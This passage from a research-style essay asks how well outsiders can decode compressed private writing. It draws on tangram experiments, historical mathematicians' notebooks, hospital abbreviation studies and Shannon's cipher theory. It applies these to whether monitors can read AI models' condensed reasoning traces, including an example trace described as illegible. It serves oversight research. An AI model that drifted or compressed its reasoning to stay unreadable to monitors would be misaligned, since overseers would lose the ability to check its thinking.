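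The divergence argument also assumes that speakers take care to be understandable when listeners are present. Catchpole reviews evidence that they do so inconsistently. In one experiment by Haywood, Pickering and Branigan, people took turns telling each other to move objects around a grid. "Put the penguin in the cup on the star" is ambiguous if the grid contains one penguin in a cup, another penguin on its own and an empty cup. Saying "the penguin that's in the cup" removes the ambiguity. Speakers added "that's" more often when the grid was ambiguous, but their tendency to copy their partner's wording was the more reliable effect. Other experiments found no such care to avoid ambiguity.

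Catchpole suggests that the easiest thing to say is usually also the easiest to understand. If so, people's language should change less without a listener than the divergence argument implies, because much of what keeps it readable was not done for the listener. But people do know that newcomers need more explanation. In several studies, speakers who had settled on short names with one partner went back to long descriptions with a new one. A writer who never expects a new reader doesn't have that reason to spell things out.

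### What strangers miss, and what they still get

Schober and Clark (1989) added a third person to the tangram task, an overhearer who listened to the whole exchange and arranged the same figures but could not speak. Overhearers did worse than the matchers, although both had heard the same words. Catchpole takes this to mean that interaction itself helps, since a matcher can ask about whatever puzzles her, while an overhearer depends on the matcher to ask the right question. Overhearers who joined in the third round did worse than those who had listened from the start.

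Listeners who can't ask questions still do better when they overhear someone else's. Fox Tree (1999) recorded people describing tangrams to a partner who either could talk freely or had to stay silent. New listeners who heard the recordings identified the figures more accurately from the conversations. Perhaps the partners happened to ask what the new listeners would have asked, or perhaps the speakers gave better descriptions because they had someone to answer. Most notebooks resemble the recordings with the silent partner.

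Strangers can still recover a surprising amount of the meaning. Clark and Schaefer (1987) asked pairs to hide their meaning from people listening in, but the listeners could often work out which item the pair meant. Shorthand that is not meant to hide anything should usually give an outsider some clues to its meaning, since even deliberate concealment often fails.

*Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct measurement of how much strangers can understand. It used transcripts from a large set of online tangram games, in which groups of two to six people communicated by typing into a chat box. All the games used the same 12 figures and lasted six rounds. In one experiment, 60 new readers each saw 60 transcripts from the first and last rounds, in a jumbled order, and picked the figure they thought the players meant. They were right 62% of the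 time, compared with 8.3% (1 in 12) for blind guessing. The original players did better.

Last-round descriptions tended to be harder for the newcomers, but in this experiment the difference could have been due to chance. A second experiment with another 60 readers found a clearer drop. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, were 0.64 times as high for last-round descriptions as for first-round ones. If readers would get a first-round description right 62% of the time, that would bring the figure down to about 51%:

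0.62 / 0.38 ≈ 1.63, and 1.63 × 0.64 ≈ 1.04, which is a 51% chance

The drop depended on how the original players had communicated. Strangers had less trouble with late descriptions from games where listeners could answer only with four emoji and the players took turns describing. In the first experiment, late descriptions from six-player games were also easier to follow than those from two-player games. A describer with five listeners has to find words that suit them all, whereas two people can settle on something odder. Nobody in these games was alone, so they don't show whether descriptions people wrote only for themselves would be even harder to follow, which would support the divergence camp. The trend might not continue that far, because the drawing experiments show that taking away the partner can also take away the pressure to simplify.

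Boyce and colleagues also examined which descriptions newcomers struggled to understand. Length did not predict success in the first experiment, and longer descriptions helped only slightly in the second. Similarity to the descriptions other groups had given in similar games mattered much more. Newcomers did well with short, obvious names and badly with unusual ones, especially those from the last round. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, it gives experimental support to the distinction between abbreviation and semantic drift: a text can lose most of its words and stay readable, provided that the words it keeps are ones a stranger might have chosen.

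Boyce and colleagues relate this to models that treat reading as a joint guess about what a writer is referring to and how that writer uses words. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

P(target, usage | words) ∝ P(words | target, usage) × P(target) × P(usage)

The last factor is how a reader expects the writer to use words. Most readers expect ordinary English, perhaps with small personal variations, so they can guess that "rabbit" refers to a figure with long ears. If two players call a figure "Dave", after a friend who sleeps in odd positions, knowing ordinary English is almost no help, and the reader has to learn the usage from other examples.

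The researchers also used a computer model, CLIP, to test how much of the shorthand rests on ordinary meanings. CLIP was trained to match images with their English captions and had no information about any group's history. It chose the right figure for 31% of descriptions. With an extra component trained on nine-tenths of the descriptions, it chose correctly for 55% of the rest. It did worse than people, but no worse on later rounds than on earlier ones. This may be partly because it handled short descriptions better than long ones, which look less like captions.

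### Does the history help?

People who are optimistic about recovering the meaning of such messages expect a stranger to do better with the whole record. Boyce and colleagues tested this on ten games, chosen because their descriptions became much shorter and used unusual names. Each of 196 readers saw all 72 descriptions from one game, either in their original order or shuffled. Seeing them in the original order raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 2.2, which would turn a 60% chance of success into about 77%.

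Having played in the original game helped more than reading the pages in order. Estimated separately, reading in order multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, and having been a player multiplied them by a further 4.35. A reader who was right 60% of the time would therefore be right about 77% of the time with the pages in order, and about 94% if they had also been a player. So reading in order gives a stranger some of the players' advantage, but not most of it. Boyce and colleagues warn that the original players may also have tried harder or spent more time, which could explain some of the gap.

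The order helped slightly less in the later rounds, though this result was borderline. That is odd, since a history should be most useful for the shortest and strangest names. In both groups, readers' odds of success rose by about 2% per description, or roughly fourfold over 72 descriptions, so people learned something about the group's usage even from a shuffled record.

However, they found out after each answer whether they were right, which helped them improve. Someone who misreads an abbreviation in a notebook gets no such feedback and may keep misreading it. A monitor reading a model's trace can sometimes check a guess against what the model did next, but often nobody will correct a wrong guess. The improvement over a game therefore shows what strangers can learn with feedback, and may overstate what they could learn from the text alone.

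This evidence only modestly supports divergence over time. The experiments are close to a fair test, because readers saw early and late descriptions separately in some games and the full sequence in others. Late descriptions were harder to understand under some conditions and no harder under others. In the ten specially chosen games, readers who saw the descriptions in shuffled order did as well on the last round as on the first. But the original students played only six rounds in a single sitting. They were still using English words for things that the figures resembled, and had no time to build new names on top of old ones, as someone might over twenty years of notes.

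### From single names to a line of reasoning

Picking the right tangram shows that a reader knows what "the ice skater" refers to. Of the three levels of recovery, the reader has reached the signs and a small part of the content. The test doesn't show whether the reader could follow an argument in which the ice skater was one step.

The task also makes recovery easier than usual, because the reader can see the 12 possible answers. Even a poor clue can be enough if it favours one picture over the other eleven. The engineer's notebook has no list of what "hot" might mean, so a reader who never thinks of the correct meaning cannot choose it. Colours are a little better in this respect, since everyone knows roughly what colours there are, but they too are a much smaller set than the ideas that might appear in someone's working notes.

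A stranger who can understand most single items may also still fail to understand a whole sequence. If a stranger had a 62% chance of understanding each line of a five-line argument, and understanding one line didn't help with the others, the chance of understanding all five would be 0.62⁵, or about 9%. At 94% per line, it would be about 73%. In a real argument, a reader who has understood the first and third lines can often guess the second, so the true figure should be higher. But the guess may be a plausible step that the writer never took, and a test in which readers only have to identify the right picture cannot detect that.

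Of these experiments, the closest to connected thought is Kraut, Lewis and Swezey (1982), in which people watched a film and then described its plot to a listener while another person overheard. Some listeners could respond freely, some could say only one word at a time, and some could not make themselves heard. The more feedback the speakers got, the better their accounts were. Listeners who could respond freely were also better at retelling the story and answering questions about it. As with tangrams, listeners generally did better than overhearers, so the overhearers' disadvantage is not limited to descriptions of abstract shapes.

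Catchpole points out weaknesses in the design. The speakers did not know that the researchers had restricted the feedback, so they may have taken silence for confusion or for perfect understanding and adjusted their accounts. Listeners in the silent condition talked into disconnected microphones, and their unanswered questions could have distracted them. The researchers also urged the listeners who could respond freely to respond as much as possible, which may have made them concentrate harder than people usually do. And although the events of a plot follow from one another, every speaker was describing them to somebody else rather than making notes for themselves.

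## What happened when others had to read experts' private notes?

People who keep working notebooks usually write only for themselves, so their notes are closer to inner speech than a description given to a partner is. In *Notebooks of The Mind* (1997), the psycholinguist Vera John-Steiner noted that people planning their work often write in a telegraphic style, and she compared these jottings with Vygotsky's condensed inner speech. She drew on more than fifty interviews with artists, writers and scientists and, according to The Marginalian's *Pioneering Psycholinguist Vera John-Steiner on How Creativity Works* (2014), on existing notebooks, journals and letters.

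The comparison gives a reason to expect that outsiders will have trouble, but it doesn't measure how much. The people John-Steiner interviewed could explain what they meant, while readers of a dead person's notebooks have only what the writer left behind.

### Shorthand and secrecy

Samuel Pepys, an English naval official, kept a diary in shorthand from 1660 to 1669. It sat in a Cambridge college library for about a century before anyone read it through. In 1819 the college hired a student, John Smith, to transcribe its more than one million words, which took him about three years. Another reader had already worked out some of the signs for him. But Smith did not know that Pepys had used Thomas Shelton's published system, or that the library held a copy of Shelton's manual.

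After Smith identified nearly all the signs in Pepys's diary, he had little difficulty with the meaning. Shelton's shorthand shortens how words are written but leaves the sentences intact. Pepys explains in ordinary English why he went to the office or quarrelled with his wife, so a reader can often follow his reasons. The diary is probably the most famous private notebook ever decoded, but it is a poor model of condensed thought because it is closer to ordinary prose in an unfamiliar alphabet.

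Pepys did want some privacy, and in passages about his affairs with women he mixed in words from Spanish, French and Latin. Isaac Newton hid his meaning much more thoroughly in a letter of 1676 intended for Leibniz. He wanted to be able to prove later that he already had the calculus, without telling Leibniz what it was. He took a Latin sentence and sent only a count of its letters, beginning 6accdæ13eff, which stands for six a's, two c's, one d, one æ, thirteen e's and two f's. The sentence describes the problem of taking an equation that involves any number of changing quantities and finding their rates of change, and the reverse, but it doesn't give the method. Until Newton published the sentence in 1687, a reader had almost no chance of recovering it from the letter counts.

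People who abbreviate a note leave out what they expect to remember and keep what they need to recall the rest. Newton discarded the order of the letters in his anagram because a reader would need it. An unsolved anagram is therefore no evidence that ordinary private notes are unreadable. Both can look like a string of odd characters to a stranger, but the signs left in an abbreviated note still give clues to its meaning.

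The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel wrote his private notes in Gabelsberger shorthand, a German system he learned at school. About four million people used it before a new standard replaced it in 1924. The University of Helsinki's *Gabelsberger stenography*, written by a team that transcribes his notes, explains the rules. Each letter becomes a loop or a stroke. Writers usually leave out vowels in the middle of a word, or indicate them by raising or lowering the next consonant. They drop endings that a reader can restore from German grammar, and they use single signs for common words. These rules remove redundancy, the part of a text that a reader could predict from the rest.

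The Helsinki team finds that even an experienced reader of Gödel's shorthand notes has to understand what he is saying and apply "a clear dose of guesswork". This is true even though his notes should be about as easy as shorthand gets. His handwriting is neat, his textbooks survive, and he nearly always used the milder of the system's two levels, which keeps every word of a sentence. But the notes have so little redundancy that the signs and their content are hard to recover separately. A reader has to know the shorthand to start at all, and may also have to know the logic to choose between two possible words. The team considers itself lucky to have three members who can read the shorthand.

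The shortage of such readers has slowed the work. Gödel died in 1978. *Future tasks for Gödel scholars* (Dawson and Dawson, 2005) reports that the editors of his *Collected Works* meant to include transcriptions from his mathematical workbooks but had to leave them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel* reports that several teams have transcribed some or all of his philosophical notebooks in recent years. The translator of the shorthand notebooks behind Gödel's best-known result, the incompleteness theorems, needed a colleague's help with many difficult passages.

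Even a perfect transcription of private notes may not include the reasoning behind them. *Reconstructing Gödel* (2014) discusses a list of 14 numbered assertions that Gödel titled "My philosophical viewpoint" and did not elaborate on. Scholars connect the list with a lecture he began preparing in the early 1960s and never gave. Anyone can now read the 14 statements, but readers have to reconstruct what led Gödel to each one.

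### Formulas with nothing between them

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann left out most of the words between the formulas in his notes, which made them hard to read even though he used no shorthand system. After he died in 1866, his friend Richard Dedekind took charge of his papers and, with Heinrich Weber, published a collected edition in 1876. Weber wrote that most of the posthumous writings contained only formulas, with very little to show how they were connected.

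Dedekind had particular trouble with one set of Riemann's pages. The pencil had faded so badly that he called them the "very pale manuscript". He spent several weeks on them in 1876 and feared that they would give him nightmares. He eventually transcribed them all, checked each formula and corrected the wrong ones. To check the formulas, he had to develop his own approach to the subject over several hundred pages of notes and compare his results with Riemann's, sometimes by testing numerical examples.

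Dedekind recovered what the pale manuscript states, but he could say much less about its purpose. His published commentary mostly sets out his own mathematics. Based partly on the date on one fragment, he suggested that Riemann had been looking for examples of functions that jump infinitely often in every interval. At least one later mathematician has rejected that interpretation.

Weber faced a similar problem when he turned 27 pages of Riemann's handwritten notes on electricity in parallel cylinders into a four-page essay. The formulas are Riemann's, but most of the sentences seem to be Weber's, since they are hard to find in the manuscript. In 1882 the mathematician Felix Klein warned Henri Poincaré that it would be difficult to tell how much of the essay Weber had contributed. Readers get a clear line of reasoning, but may credit Riemann with steps that Weber added.

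The editors also had to decide what to do when a text looked wrong. While proofreading Riemann's 1859 paper on prime numbers, Weber calculated a different result for part of a formula. He left the formula unchanged in the 1876 edition, assuming that Riemann was probably right and that he himself was missing the proof. In the 1892 edition, he added a note calling it a likely misprint. This shows how hard it is for readers to tell a writer's mistake from their own failure to understand, even in a text written for other people.

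The most celebrated recovery, from Riemann's papers, came much later. In 1859 Riemann told Karl Weierstrass that he had found a new way to express the zeta function but hadn't yet simplified it enough to publish. (The zeros of this function, the inputs where it equals zero, govern how the primes are spread among the whole numbers.) Weber printed the remark in 1876, so mathematicians knew that the papers might contain something valuable. The papers entered the university library at Göttingen in 1895. According to Derbyshire's *Prime Obsession* (2003), several researchers tried to read them before the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel, but all failed, either because the notes were so fragmentary and disorganized or because the researchers lacked the necessary mathematics.

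Siegel had a good idea of what Riemann's scattered pages were about because others had already found some of the results in them. In *On Riemann's Nachlass for Analytic Number Theory*, Siegel (1932) says that a librarian named Distel had found the formula in the papers several decades earlier. Erich Bessel-Hagen had found another new formula for the zeta function there in 1926. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood, working in England without access to Riemann's method, had rediscovered the main part of the first formula in 1920.

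For a point at height t on the line where mathematicians look for zeros, the formula reads:

e^(iϑ) · ζ(½ + it) = 2 · Σ cos(ϑ − t · log n) / √n + correction

The sum runs over the whole numbers n from 1 to √(t/2π), and ϑ is an angle that depends only on t. At t = 1,000 the sum has 12 terms, which makes the zeros far easier to locate than with the method others used in the 1920s. Riemann also had a procedure to calculate the correction piece by piece, which went beyond what Hardy and Littlewood had found.

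Siegel describes notes in which disconnected formulas share a page and Riemann often wrote down only one side of an equation. Riemann also left out error estimates, even at crucial points, and a mathematician needs those to know that a formula is reliable. Siegel concluded that the fragments needed "a free adaptation", and the derivation he published contains error estimates that the notes lack. He recovered the formula and enough of Riemann's method to describe particular tricks Riemann used, but parts of the finished proof are Siegel's own.

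He could also test his reading by checking whether the formula gave the right numbers. Historians seldom have such a good way to check what a private note means. Riemann had calculated a few zeros himself and put the first at height 14.1386, close to the true value of about 14.1347.

In the same letter, Riemann told Weierstrass that nearly all the zeros up to any great height lie on that line, but this claim could not be checked the same way. Siegel searched the papers for an argument and found none. He thought an informal look at the formula had probably guided Riemann. Arias De Reyna (2024), in *Report on some papers related to the function R(s) found by Siegel*, follows up a function that Siegel found in the notes and suggests other possible ways to prove the claim, but does not prove it. After 165 years, nobody can tell whether Riemann wrote down an argument that was later lost or relied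 only on a pattern.

### Theorems without proofs

Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught Indian mathematician, died in 1920 at the age of 32. According to the University of Illinois' *Proving the Claims Made by Ramanujan in His Notebooks*, he left three notebooks stating some 3,000 to 4,000 theorems without proofs. He is said to have done much of his early work on a slate, which would help explain why the proofs are missing, and readers can't recover working that was never put on paper.

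Hardy had brought Ramanujan to England and worked closely with him for years, so he had about as much in common with the writer as any editor could. In 1923 he spent three to four months on a single chapter of the second notebook, according to IMSc, a mathematics institute in Chennai. He concluded that checking all the results would be a very heavy undertaking and went back to his own research. In 1929 G. N. Watson agreed to take on the task with the help of B. M. Wilson. He estimated that it would need at least five years of hard work, according to the University of Illinois' *Bruce C Berndt*. Wilson died young. *A look back at Ramanujan's Notebooks* (Birch, 1975) noted that nobody had completed the job.

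The American mathematician Bruce Berndt eventually completed an edition of Ramanujan's notebooks, and he described the work in a 2001 interview with K. Srinivasa Rao. In May 1977 he began trying to prove all 87 results in one chapter, which occupied him for about a year. He then learned that Watson's and Wilson's notes had survived, obtained a copy and went back almost to the beginning. He said he could not have finished the edition without Watson's work on four of the later chapters. He had no such notes for the disorganized parts of the notebooks, but former students and specialists around the world helped him when he got stuck. The edition runs to five volumes, and the last appeared about twenty years after he began. By his own count it covers 3,254 entries, though he said someone else might count 3,000 or 3,500.

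Proving a theorem is strong evidence that the reader has understood it, because misreading a sign would usually turn a true statement into a false one that no one could prove. Berndt's edition is therefore among the best examples of recovered content in the history of mathematics. Ramanujan's reasoning is harder to recover. Berndt told Rao about a list of 40 identities, all of which mathematicians had proved by then. For many of them, the only known proofs used modular forms, which are highly symmetrical functions, in ways that Ramanujan evidently did not know. He must have reached those results by some other route. Berndt expected two of his students to look for proofs that used only what Ramanujan would have known. If they succeeded, they would have found a route he could have taken, but they still wouldn't know whether he took it.

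Specialists with enough time recovered much of what Riemann's and Ramanujan's notes state, even from fragments, as the optimists would expect. But they often had to invent the reasoning or leave it unexplained, which supports the pessimists. The cases say less about whether private language drifts, because these writers mostly used standard notation, and their readers struggled far more with missing steps than with familiar symbols that had changed meaning. Mathematical notation may also drift less than ordinary words, since a writer who changed a symbol's meaning would soon get wrong answers from older pages.

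### Which notes find a reader

The notebooks described so far are a biased sample, because they all belonged to famous people and someone eventually managed to read much of each one. Notes that nobody could decode rarely become well known, and nobody ever tries to decode most private notes.

Another bundle of Ramanujan's papers, now called the lost notebook, nearly disappeared. *Uncovering Ramanujan's "Lost" Notebook* (2012) tells the story through interviews with the mathematicians involved. Ramanujan's widow told Berndt that people had stolen some of his papers during the funeral. In 1923 the University of Madras sent Hardy a package of other papers that probably included the notebook, which Hardy seems to have passed on to Watson. When Watson died, he left a huge number of papers in his study. The mathematician J. M. Whittaker visited the house to prepare an obituary a few days before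 most of them were due to be burned. He could save only a few. The notebook reached a Cambridge college library in 1968 and lay there unnoticed for seven years.

In the spring of 1976, the American mathematician George Andrews opened the box in Cambridge and recognized Ramanujan's handwriting. He specialized in the kind of mathematics the pages contained and soon published some of the identities. The notebook holds about 650 results, and in 2001 Berndt still had no idea how to prove some of the formulas.

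Nobody can work out a success rate by counting famous cases, because the count leaves out papers that families threw out and boxes that no specialist opened. If Whittaker had arrived a week later, the lost notebook would also be missing from the count, rather than listed among the notes that nobody could read.

Selection also occurs within the archives that survive. Dedekind and Weber chose which of Riemann's manuscripts to publish, and they required, among other things, that a text be understandable, if necessary after they had worked on it. Weber admitted that many other passages remained in the archive because nobody had deciphered them. Someone who judges the readability of Riemann's notes from the printed edition therefore sees mainly the notes his editors could read.

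Some readings that seem successful may be wrong. Scholars have concluded that certain texts early editors published as Leibniz's work are artefacts of the editing. A failure is obvious when the reader gives up, but a fluent, plausible misreading can go unnoticed for decades before anyone compares it with the manuscript.

The readers were exceptional too. Dedekind and Siegel were among the leading mathematicians of their day, and Berndt worked on one man's notebooks for a large part of his career. The work took from several weeks for a few faded pages to two decades for three notebooks. People make that much effort when they expect to find new theorems, but not to read a stranger's shopping list or the notes of a colleague they can ask.

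### How often ordinary readers fail

Hospital notes provide a less biased sample because researchers can choose the abbreviations and the readers before knowing who will understand them. Doctors write these notes for colleagues as well as themselves, so their abbreviations should be easier to understand than private ones.

*Ambiguous abbreviations* (Sheppard, Weidner and Zakai, 2008) audited the notes of a children's department in Birmingham, England. It found 3,668 abbreviations in 168 sets of medical notes, or about 22 per set, and another 221 in 25 of the sheets that doctors use to hand over patients at the end of a shift. The study then tested how many of a selection other people could interpret. Paediatricians recognized between 56% and 94%, and other healthcare professionals between 31% and 63%, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *Warning over risk of medical abbreviations*. The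 second group was not limited to doctors from other specialties, so the figures can't separate the effect of specialty from that of general medical training.

One of the abbreviations was "TOF", which can stand for tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect, or tracheo-oesophageal fistula, an abnormal connection between the windpipe and the gullet. Both affect newborn babies, so a reader who knows only one meaning has no reason to suspect a mistake.

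Other hospital studies found similar failure rates. Parvaiz and Subramanian (2008), in *The use of abbreviations in medical records in a multidisciplinary world*, tested abbreviations from orthopaedics. Orthopaedic surgeons did best but interpreted only 57% correctly. Sinha, McDermott and colleagues (2011), in *Use of abbreviations by healthcare professionals*, collected abbreviations from surgical patients' records over ten days and put them in a questionnaire. The average score across 209 completed questionnaires was 43%. Doctors in their first year after medical school scored highest, perhaps because junior doctors write so many of the notes. If so, daily use of a shorthand matters more for reading it than seniority or general expertise.

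Abbreviations are easier to learn when they recur, but many do not. *General practitioner understanding of abbreviations used in hospital discharge letters*, an Australian study of letters that hospitals send to family doctors, examined 200 letters and found that almost half of the abbreviations appeared only once. A family doctor who read all 200 letters would have only one sentence from which to work out each of these. The study also suggests that usage may vary between hospitals.

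These studies count right answers but show little about what kind of help makes a difference. *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* (Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of reader on the same material. Clinicians wrote short passages in the style of medical notes and supplied the intended meaning of each abbreviation. One passage in the paper describes a man "with chronic lbp who failed pt". Here "lbp" means low back pain and "pt" means physical therapy, although "pt" also commonly means "patient".

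The researchers gave 30 of these passages to three people from each group and asked them to expand only the abbreviations they felt reasonably confident about. They also tested a language model trained for the task.

| Reader | Abbreviations they tried to expand | Correct, of those they tried | Correct, of all abbreviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 34.9% | 82.8% | 28.6% |
| Lay people with Google | 82.9% | 90.0% | 74.5% |
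| Medical students | 91.3% | 97.1% | 88.7% |
| Physicians | 92.4% | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| The language model | 98.4% | 99.2% | 97.6% |

Lay people did badly mainly because they skipped about two-thirds of the abbreviations. When they did try, they were right more than four times out of five. Using Google more than doubled their overall score, which suggests that much of the gap between lay readers and doctors in reading abbreviations comes from knowing meanings that anyone can look up. More worryingly, even with Google, lay readers got about one in ten of their attempts wrong, and physicians got about one in 25 wrong, although the instructions told everyone to skip anything they were unsure of.

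The physicians' overall score probably understates what they knew, because they were not allowed to search the web and left some abbreviations, such as "cm", unexpanded because they use them every day. With only three people in each group, small differences between the groups mean little. The physicians still did much better than the surgeons and paediatricians in several of the hospital studies. Seeing each abbreviation in a sentence may have helped them, and clinicians who write passages for a study may also choose more conventional abbreviations than they would at the end of a night shift.

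Everyone in this comparison was decoding abbreviations. Rajkomar and colleagues point out that a correct expansion doesn't guarantee comprehension, since a patient who learns that "TOF" means tetralogy of Fallot may still not know what that is. They cite an experiment in which patients understood 62% of ten common abbreviations, and 95% when they saw the full terms instead. Rare terms could be much harder. No one tested whether readers could tell why a doctor had chosen a treatment.

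The language model learned from public web pages about health. Using a dictionary of known abbreviations, the researchers shortened medical phrases in those pages, so that "atrial fibrillation" became "af", and trained the model to restore the originals. Whenever the model expanded an abbreviation in the test, its answer came from that dictionary. It could use context to choose among three or more meanings of "pt", which many lay readers could not do. But this is skill with established abbreviations, and the dictionary would have no entry for a sign that a doctor made up for one patient.

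The 97.6% figure is dated, because general-purpose language models have improved enormously since Rajkomar and colleagues published it in December 2022. Even then, their paper cited work in which such a model could expand clinical abbreviations without special training. Some later research has focused on local usage. Mohd Sulaiman, Bulgiba and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, trained a much simpler system on 29,895 discharge summaries from Malaysia so that it could learn how doctors there use words. They designed it for hospitals with limited computing resources and for analysing records afterwards, not for use at the bedside.

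## How much must a compressed text contain for an outsider to decode it?

When Siegel and Berndt began work, they couldn't know whether Riemann's and Ramanujan's pages contained enough clues to determine their meaning. For a simple cipher, a codebreaker can estimate how much text is enough. The amount depends on how much the codebreaker doesn't know about the writer's signs and how predictable the hidden text is. Both factors also matter for reading notebooks and reasoning traces, though these are messier than ciphers.

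### What predictable letters are good for

A writer who dropped the u from every "qu" would save space without losing information, because English readers know that u follows q. The u is redundant, like the word endings that Gödel's shorthand left out.

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, measured this redundancy with a guessing game. As Shannon described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, treating spaces as letters, and learned the right letter after each wrong guess. In a passage of 129 letters about a dim room, the person guessed 89 correctly. Shannon put a dash in place of each of those, so that "reading lamp on the desk" became:

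`REA----------O------D---`

This line still contains all the information in the original, but only for a reader who would always make the same guesses as the first person. Shannon imagined giving it to that person's "identical twin". The twin guesses at each dash, knows that the guess is right, and copies the printed letters where the first person guessed wrong.

Shannon expressed the result in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying a letter picked at random from 26 takes log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits. Shannon estimated that each letter of ordinary literary English adds only about one bit to what an ideal guesser already expects, which makes the text roughly 75% redundant. His earlier estimate of redundancy, which ignored patterns longer than about eight letters, was 50%.

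The predictable letters also help readers catch errors. Anyone can correct "bearimg" to "bearing", but if a smudge turns the abbreviation "brg" into "bug", the reader may not notice. A reader who doesn't know the writer's signs needs the extra letters even more, because they are the only way to tell a sensible reading from a wrong one.

### How long a cipher has to be

In a simple substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. If someone intercepts only XQQM, the word could be BOOK, KEEP or WOOD, and the four letters give no reason to prefer one. A longer message rules out more possibilities, because a key that turns the first word into BOOK will usually turn the next few into nonsense.

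Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), calculated how much text it takes before only one reading should survive. He called this length the unicity distance:

unicity distance = uncertainty about the key / redundancy per letter

A simple substitution cipher has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, so the uncertainty about the key is log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits. A common estimate is that each letter of English carries 1.5 bits of information out of a possible 4.7, which leaves 3.2 bits of redundancy. Each extra letter of the message therefore cuts the number of keys that still produce sensible English by a factor of about nine. After 20 letters, about 22 million keys should remain. The expected number falls to one after about 28 letters (88.4 / 3.2).

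The codebreaker would need about 88 letters if the text had only 1 bit of redundancy per letter. If it had no redundancy, no length would be enough, because every key would turn the message into an equally plausible text.

The figure of 28 is close to Shannon's own result partly by luck. Shannon estimated the redundancy for this purpose at about 2.3 bits per letter, which would give 38 letters. But a short message rarely contains all 26 letters, so the reader doesn't need the whole key. After allowing for that, Shannon got about 27. He reported that this matched real puzzles, which nearly always had a single solution at 30 letters and usually had several at 20.

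Shannon also described a simple way to strengthen almost any cipher by deleting the vowels first. He thought this would cut the redundancy to a third or a quarter, so a codebreaker would need three or four times as much text, or between 84 and 112 letters instead of 28. Dropping vowels alone hides very little from someone who knows English, but it makes unfamiliar signs harder to decode because the reader needs the missing letters to work out what the signs mean. The same should be true of clipped phrases and changed word senses in a reasoning trace. A stranger could cope with some clipping or some changed senses, but the two together are harder because clipping removes the context needed to work out the new senses.

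Shannon's theory also suggests when to distrust a reading that seems to work, such as the ciphers people have claimed to find in Shakespeare's plays naming Francis Bacon as the author. Shannon trusted a solution only if the same key made sense of much more text than the unicity distance, and was highly suspicious of it otherwise. By that standard, one decoded line of a notebook is weak evidence that the reading is correct.

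### When the words keep their spelling and change their meaning

A reader faces a different problem when a writer gives old words new senses. Suppose, for illustration, that a writer gives 20 familiar terms new senses, each drawn at random from 10,000 ordinary words. Identifying each sense takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, so the reader is missing about 266 bits in all, three times the uncertainty in the letter cipher.

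Dividing 266 by 3.2 gives 83 letters, which is too few, because the 20 terms alone would take up 90 at Shannon's average of 4.5 letters per word. The division counts redundancy that has nothing to do with the new senses. "Kettle" is spelled the same whatever it means, so its predictable letters don't help an outsider work out its new sense. Shannon applied his formula to ciphers and excluded codes, which replace whole words or phrases.

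The surrounding text helps the reader work out what a term means. If a sentence containing "kettle" makes nine-tenths of the candidate senses implausible, it supplies log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Four such sentences would be just enough to settle the word, so all 20 terms would take 80. If each sentence rules out only half the candidates, it supplies one bit, and the reader needs about 14 sentences per term. Almost half the abbreviations in the Australian hospital letters appeared only once. A word that appears once would still have 1,000 possible senses after a sentence that ruled out nine-tenths of the candidates.

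These numbers depend on the assumptions that the writer chooses senses at random and never changes them, and that the reader knows which 20 words to suspect. They also depend on every other word having its normal meaning and each sentence giving a fresh clue. Real notes break all of these assumptions, sometimes in ways that make them easier to decode. People rarely choose senses at random, so "hot" is far more likely to come to mean "noisy" than "Tuesday". If the reader could narrow each sense to 100 plausible candidates, the missing information would fall from 266 bits to about 133.

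A reader who doesn't know which words have changed has a harder task. Identifying 20 changed words in a vocabulary of 2,000 requires about 158 more bits, and a reader who doesn't suspect a change won't try to decode the text. The clues may also depend on one another. In "The kettle is warm, so skip the garden", a reader can't use "garden" to interpret "kettle" without first working out what "garden" means. A new sense may not match any ordinary word, in which case the right answer isn't among the 10,000.

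The senses of words can also keep changing, as that of "illusions" seemed to in o3's traces, and when they do, a longer record doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each page of a notebook supplies 20 bits of evidence about the writer's private senses, and each new sense takes 13.3 bits to identify. A reader gradually catches up if the writer adds one sense per page, but falls further behind if the writer adds two. In a related result for ciphers, Shannon proved that perfect secrecy over an unlimited message requires adding new key material at least as fast as the message produces information.

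### What the reader already knows

Shannon pointed out that a book could replace his imaginary twin. The book would list the first person's guess for every possible run of preceding letters, and anyone who had it could restore the shortened text. Subject knowledge works in much the same way, since a writer can leave out what the reader already knows.

Suppose an engineer writes that the pump needs a new "collar", using the word in a private sense. To a stranger, the word could mean any of 10,000 things, and picking the right one would take about 13 bits of information. A mechanic who knows that only eight parts of that pump ever fail needs just 3 bits, because that knowledge supplies the other 10 or so. Siegel had a similar advantage when reading Riemann's formulas.

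Codebreakers exploit this knowledge by guessing probable words. For example, they might assume that a message from a weather station contains "rain", work out what that would imply about the key, and see whether the rest of the message starts to make sense. Shannon considered this one of the most powerful ways to break a cipher. It works even against some systems designed to leave no statistical clues, because the codebreaker still knows what the message is likely to be about.

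One model trace shows how much such knowledge can help a reader. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reproduces part of it from the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. While working on a card puzzle during training, the model wrote a dense string of card symbols, arrows, skulls and invented terms. Anthropic gave the trace as an example of illegible reasoning.

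Someone who plays solitaire can still read parts of it. The trace contains "7♣→8♥", "J♥→Q♠" and "4♣→5♦", and two more arrows that each join a short run of cards to a third card. All five are legal moves in games where a card goes onto one of the opposite colour and the next higher rank. If the arrows joined cards at random, each would fit that rule about 4% of the time, and all five would fit about once in ten million. So the arrow almost certainly means "goes onto".

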